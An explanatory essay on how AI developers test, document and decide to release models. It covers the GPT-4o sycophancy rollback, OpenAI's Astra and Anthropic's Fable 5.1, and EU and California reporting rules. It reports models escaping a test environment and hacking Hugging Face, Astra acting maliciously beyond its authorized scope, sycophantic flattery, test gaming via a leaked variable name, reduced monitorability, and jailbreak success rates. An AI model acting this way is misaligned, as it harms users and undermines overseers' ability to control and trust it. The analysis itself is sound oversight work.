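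It is harder to check whether the evidence supports the claim. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of hacking-related jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol, but Fortune (2026) notes that Astra still complied with 8.5%. If the classifiers stopped 95% of jailbreak requests and failed independently of the model, about 0.4% of requests would succeed. If the prompts that get past the model also get past the classifiers, the figure could be close to 8.5%. OpenAI does not give a combined rate in *Path to Astra*.

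A developer can also make an argument look stronger by leaving out contrary evidence. OpenAI says in the seven-point overview at the start of the Astra card that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope. Much later, the card reports that UK AISI gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra took malicious actions outside the challenge, such as trying to slip harmful code into other people's software, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so these results may overstate what it would do in reality. They are still directly relevant to the claim about scope, but the overview doesn't mention them.

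### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the decision. The model had generally done well on tests of its behavior. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new version and the company compares their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the favorable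 test results over the testers and later called this "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison considers this the biggest mistake.

The A/B test had a more specific weakness, because OpenAI had started training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and also used such ratings to judge A/B tests. A model that had learned to please users would do well on a test of whether they were pleased. Testing ten times as many people would have measured their approval more precisely but would not have revealed the problem.

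OpenAI also says it had used hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to block releases. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. After the withdrawal, it promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to stop a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' impressions.

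The account leaves out who made the decision, how many testers had doubts and how strongly users preferred the update. It also gives no limit for hallucinations, so outsiders cannot tell whether later models met the new standard. One bad release does not prove that testers should always prevail, since some may have doubts about most models. If OpenAI logged testers' objections and what happened after each release, it could estimate how much weight to give those objections.

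### The delay and release of GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Astra, another OpenAI model, was not involved. But on August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra and would slow the model's development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

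OpenAI slowed down because its tests could not rule out a danger, even though they had not confirmed one. Under a rule against significant worsening, a model can be released if its test results are inconclusive. It makes sense to put the burden of proof on the developer when the possible harm is severe, though this will delay the release of some safe models.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in part of the company's training and said that its largest planned training run was on hold until it had more evidence of alignment. By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra had critical abilities and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

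OpenAI also introduced alignment tests that can stop its own staff from widely using Astra as a coding agent, along with an initial period of restricted use. These measures are necessary because a model that can hack well may do damage before any customer gets it. But in its account of internal use, OpenAI doesn't name the tests, give the pass marks or say whether any version failed. In August it said only that it required "stronger evidence of aligned behavior".

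Another unpublished limit concerns how well people and other models can monitor Astra. Astra's written reasoning reveals less about misbehavior than Sol's, but OpenAI released the model, saying that its better results on alignment tests gave the company confidence. OpenAI added that it would not accept a further decline beyond some unstated limit without new ways to demonstrate alignment. This justification is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI also relied on written reasoning to judge the replayed coding tasks, so fewer flags may partly reflect worse detection.

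OpenAI's leadership made the final decision after a recommendation from the company's Safety Advisory Group, which drew on an internal Safeguards Report. Only a summary of that report is public.

### Anthropic's release of Fable 5.1

Anthropic said in August that its guardrails prevented the kinds of behavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios. But when it published the Fable 5.1 card on September 1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents.

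Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 also handled harmful requests worse than Fable 5, but the claude.ai system prompt removed almost all of the difference. Anthropic released the model on both the API and claude.ai, although a rule against significant worsening would have blocked it on the API and allowed it on claude.ai.

Reviewers noticed during testing that the model sometimes validated self-harm as a way of coping, so Anthropic added an instruction to the claude.ai system prompt before launch. It says this partly fixed the problem. For the API, it encourages developers to add comparable safeguards where users may be in distress. That leaves thousands of companies to protect those users, and Anthropic doesn't estimate how many will follow the advice.

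Anthropic describes capability thresholds for catastrophic risks but gives no pass mark alongside the results for ordinary harmful requests. Anthropic accepted the decline, but readers can't tell how large a decline would have stopped the release or whether the company considered retraining the model first.

### What the law requires developers to keep

The EU's AI Act has the most direct rules on test records, but they apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the technical documentation required for these systems, including the testing procedures, the data, the metrics for accuracy and robustness, and "test logs and all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". The provider must also explain why its metrics suit the system and state the accuracy it expects, overall and for particular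 groups of people.

A signature identifies a person responsible for the results, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic publish their results in the company's name. But Annex IV does not specify which fields a test log must contain, so a log that omitted the grader's version or the system prompt might satisfy the wording and still be useless for checking a rate.

The EU has postponed these duties until December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems built into other products, according to Whitenack in *EU AI Act compliance audit log*.

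Article 12 of the Act separately requires high-risk systems to record events automatically while in use. Whitenack puts the minimum storage period at six months for these logs and ten years for the technical documentation. If someone reports an injury after eight months, the developer should still have its test logs but may have deleted the record of what the system did.

General-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra come under different rules. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most capable models are expected to send a Model Report to the EU's AI Office. They have to justify releasing the model, so the report comes closer than Annex IV to recording why a developer considered a risk acceptable, although its main reader is the regulator.

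California's frontier AI transparency act took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The act, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must publish a report on each of these models by the time they release it, and a system card can serve as the report. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also publish a framework that describes how they review these assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally.

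The act's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out most of the failures that hallucination and policy-violation rates measure. It covers only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, and only if the harm happens in certain ways, such as a model helping with weapons or escaping its developer's control. A chatbot that injures ten people a day with bad medical advice would pass 50 injuries within a week, but the definition would not cover them because they would be separate incidents.

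Developers may redact their reports to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the unredacted information for five years. This preserves the information removed from the report, but not necessarily the test records behind the report.

### How much developers should publish

Critics of current practice argue that outsiders cannot trace a release decision from summary rates. Outsiders can know that Astra refused 91.5% of hacking-related jailbreaks without knowing why that was enough, or whether 85% would have been. The California Legislature found that some developers' reporting was neither consistent nor sufficient, and gave this as a reason to make reporting mandatory.

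Reports can also come too late to inform users. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 but did not publish a model card until April. It defended the delay by calling the first release experimental. California's act now requires a report by the time of release, but exempts access primarily for developing or evaluating the model. A company might argue that this exemption covers a public experiment.

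Developers have good reasons to withhold some material. Many test prompts come from private conversations, and removing names does not always make a conversation anonymous. OpenAI shares its detailed scenarios for biological attacks only with selected outsiders. It also withholds details of software flaws that Astra discovered and others have not yet fixed.

Test contamination, in which a model has already seen the answers or related material, is also a practical problem. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled another published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI suspected the score was inflated and built a new test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended.

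A private test can still be flawed. In an unpublished test of protein binding, some early versions of Astra saw a variable name that included "single_true" and inferred that each question had only one right answer. OpenAI found this by reading transcripts, which is a reason to let more people read them.

Privacy, security and contamination are strong reasons to withhold prompts, transcripts and attack methods, but much weaker reasons to withhold the number of prompts, the number of test runs or the pass mark for an alignment test. One exception is the exact threshold at which a monitor blocks an account, because publishing it could help attackers stay below it.

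Kirgis and colleagues propose restricted access for independent evaluators, which would help only if the evaluators also had enough time. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra and could see its written reasoning on only two of them. UK AISI could not complete its tests of how easily people can monitor Astra when it works as an agent. An earlier version of California's act would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The final act requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors but does not require an audit.
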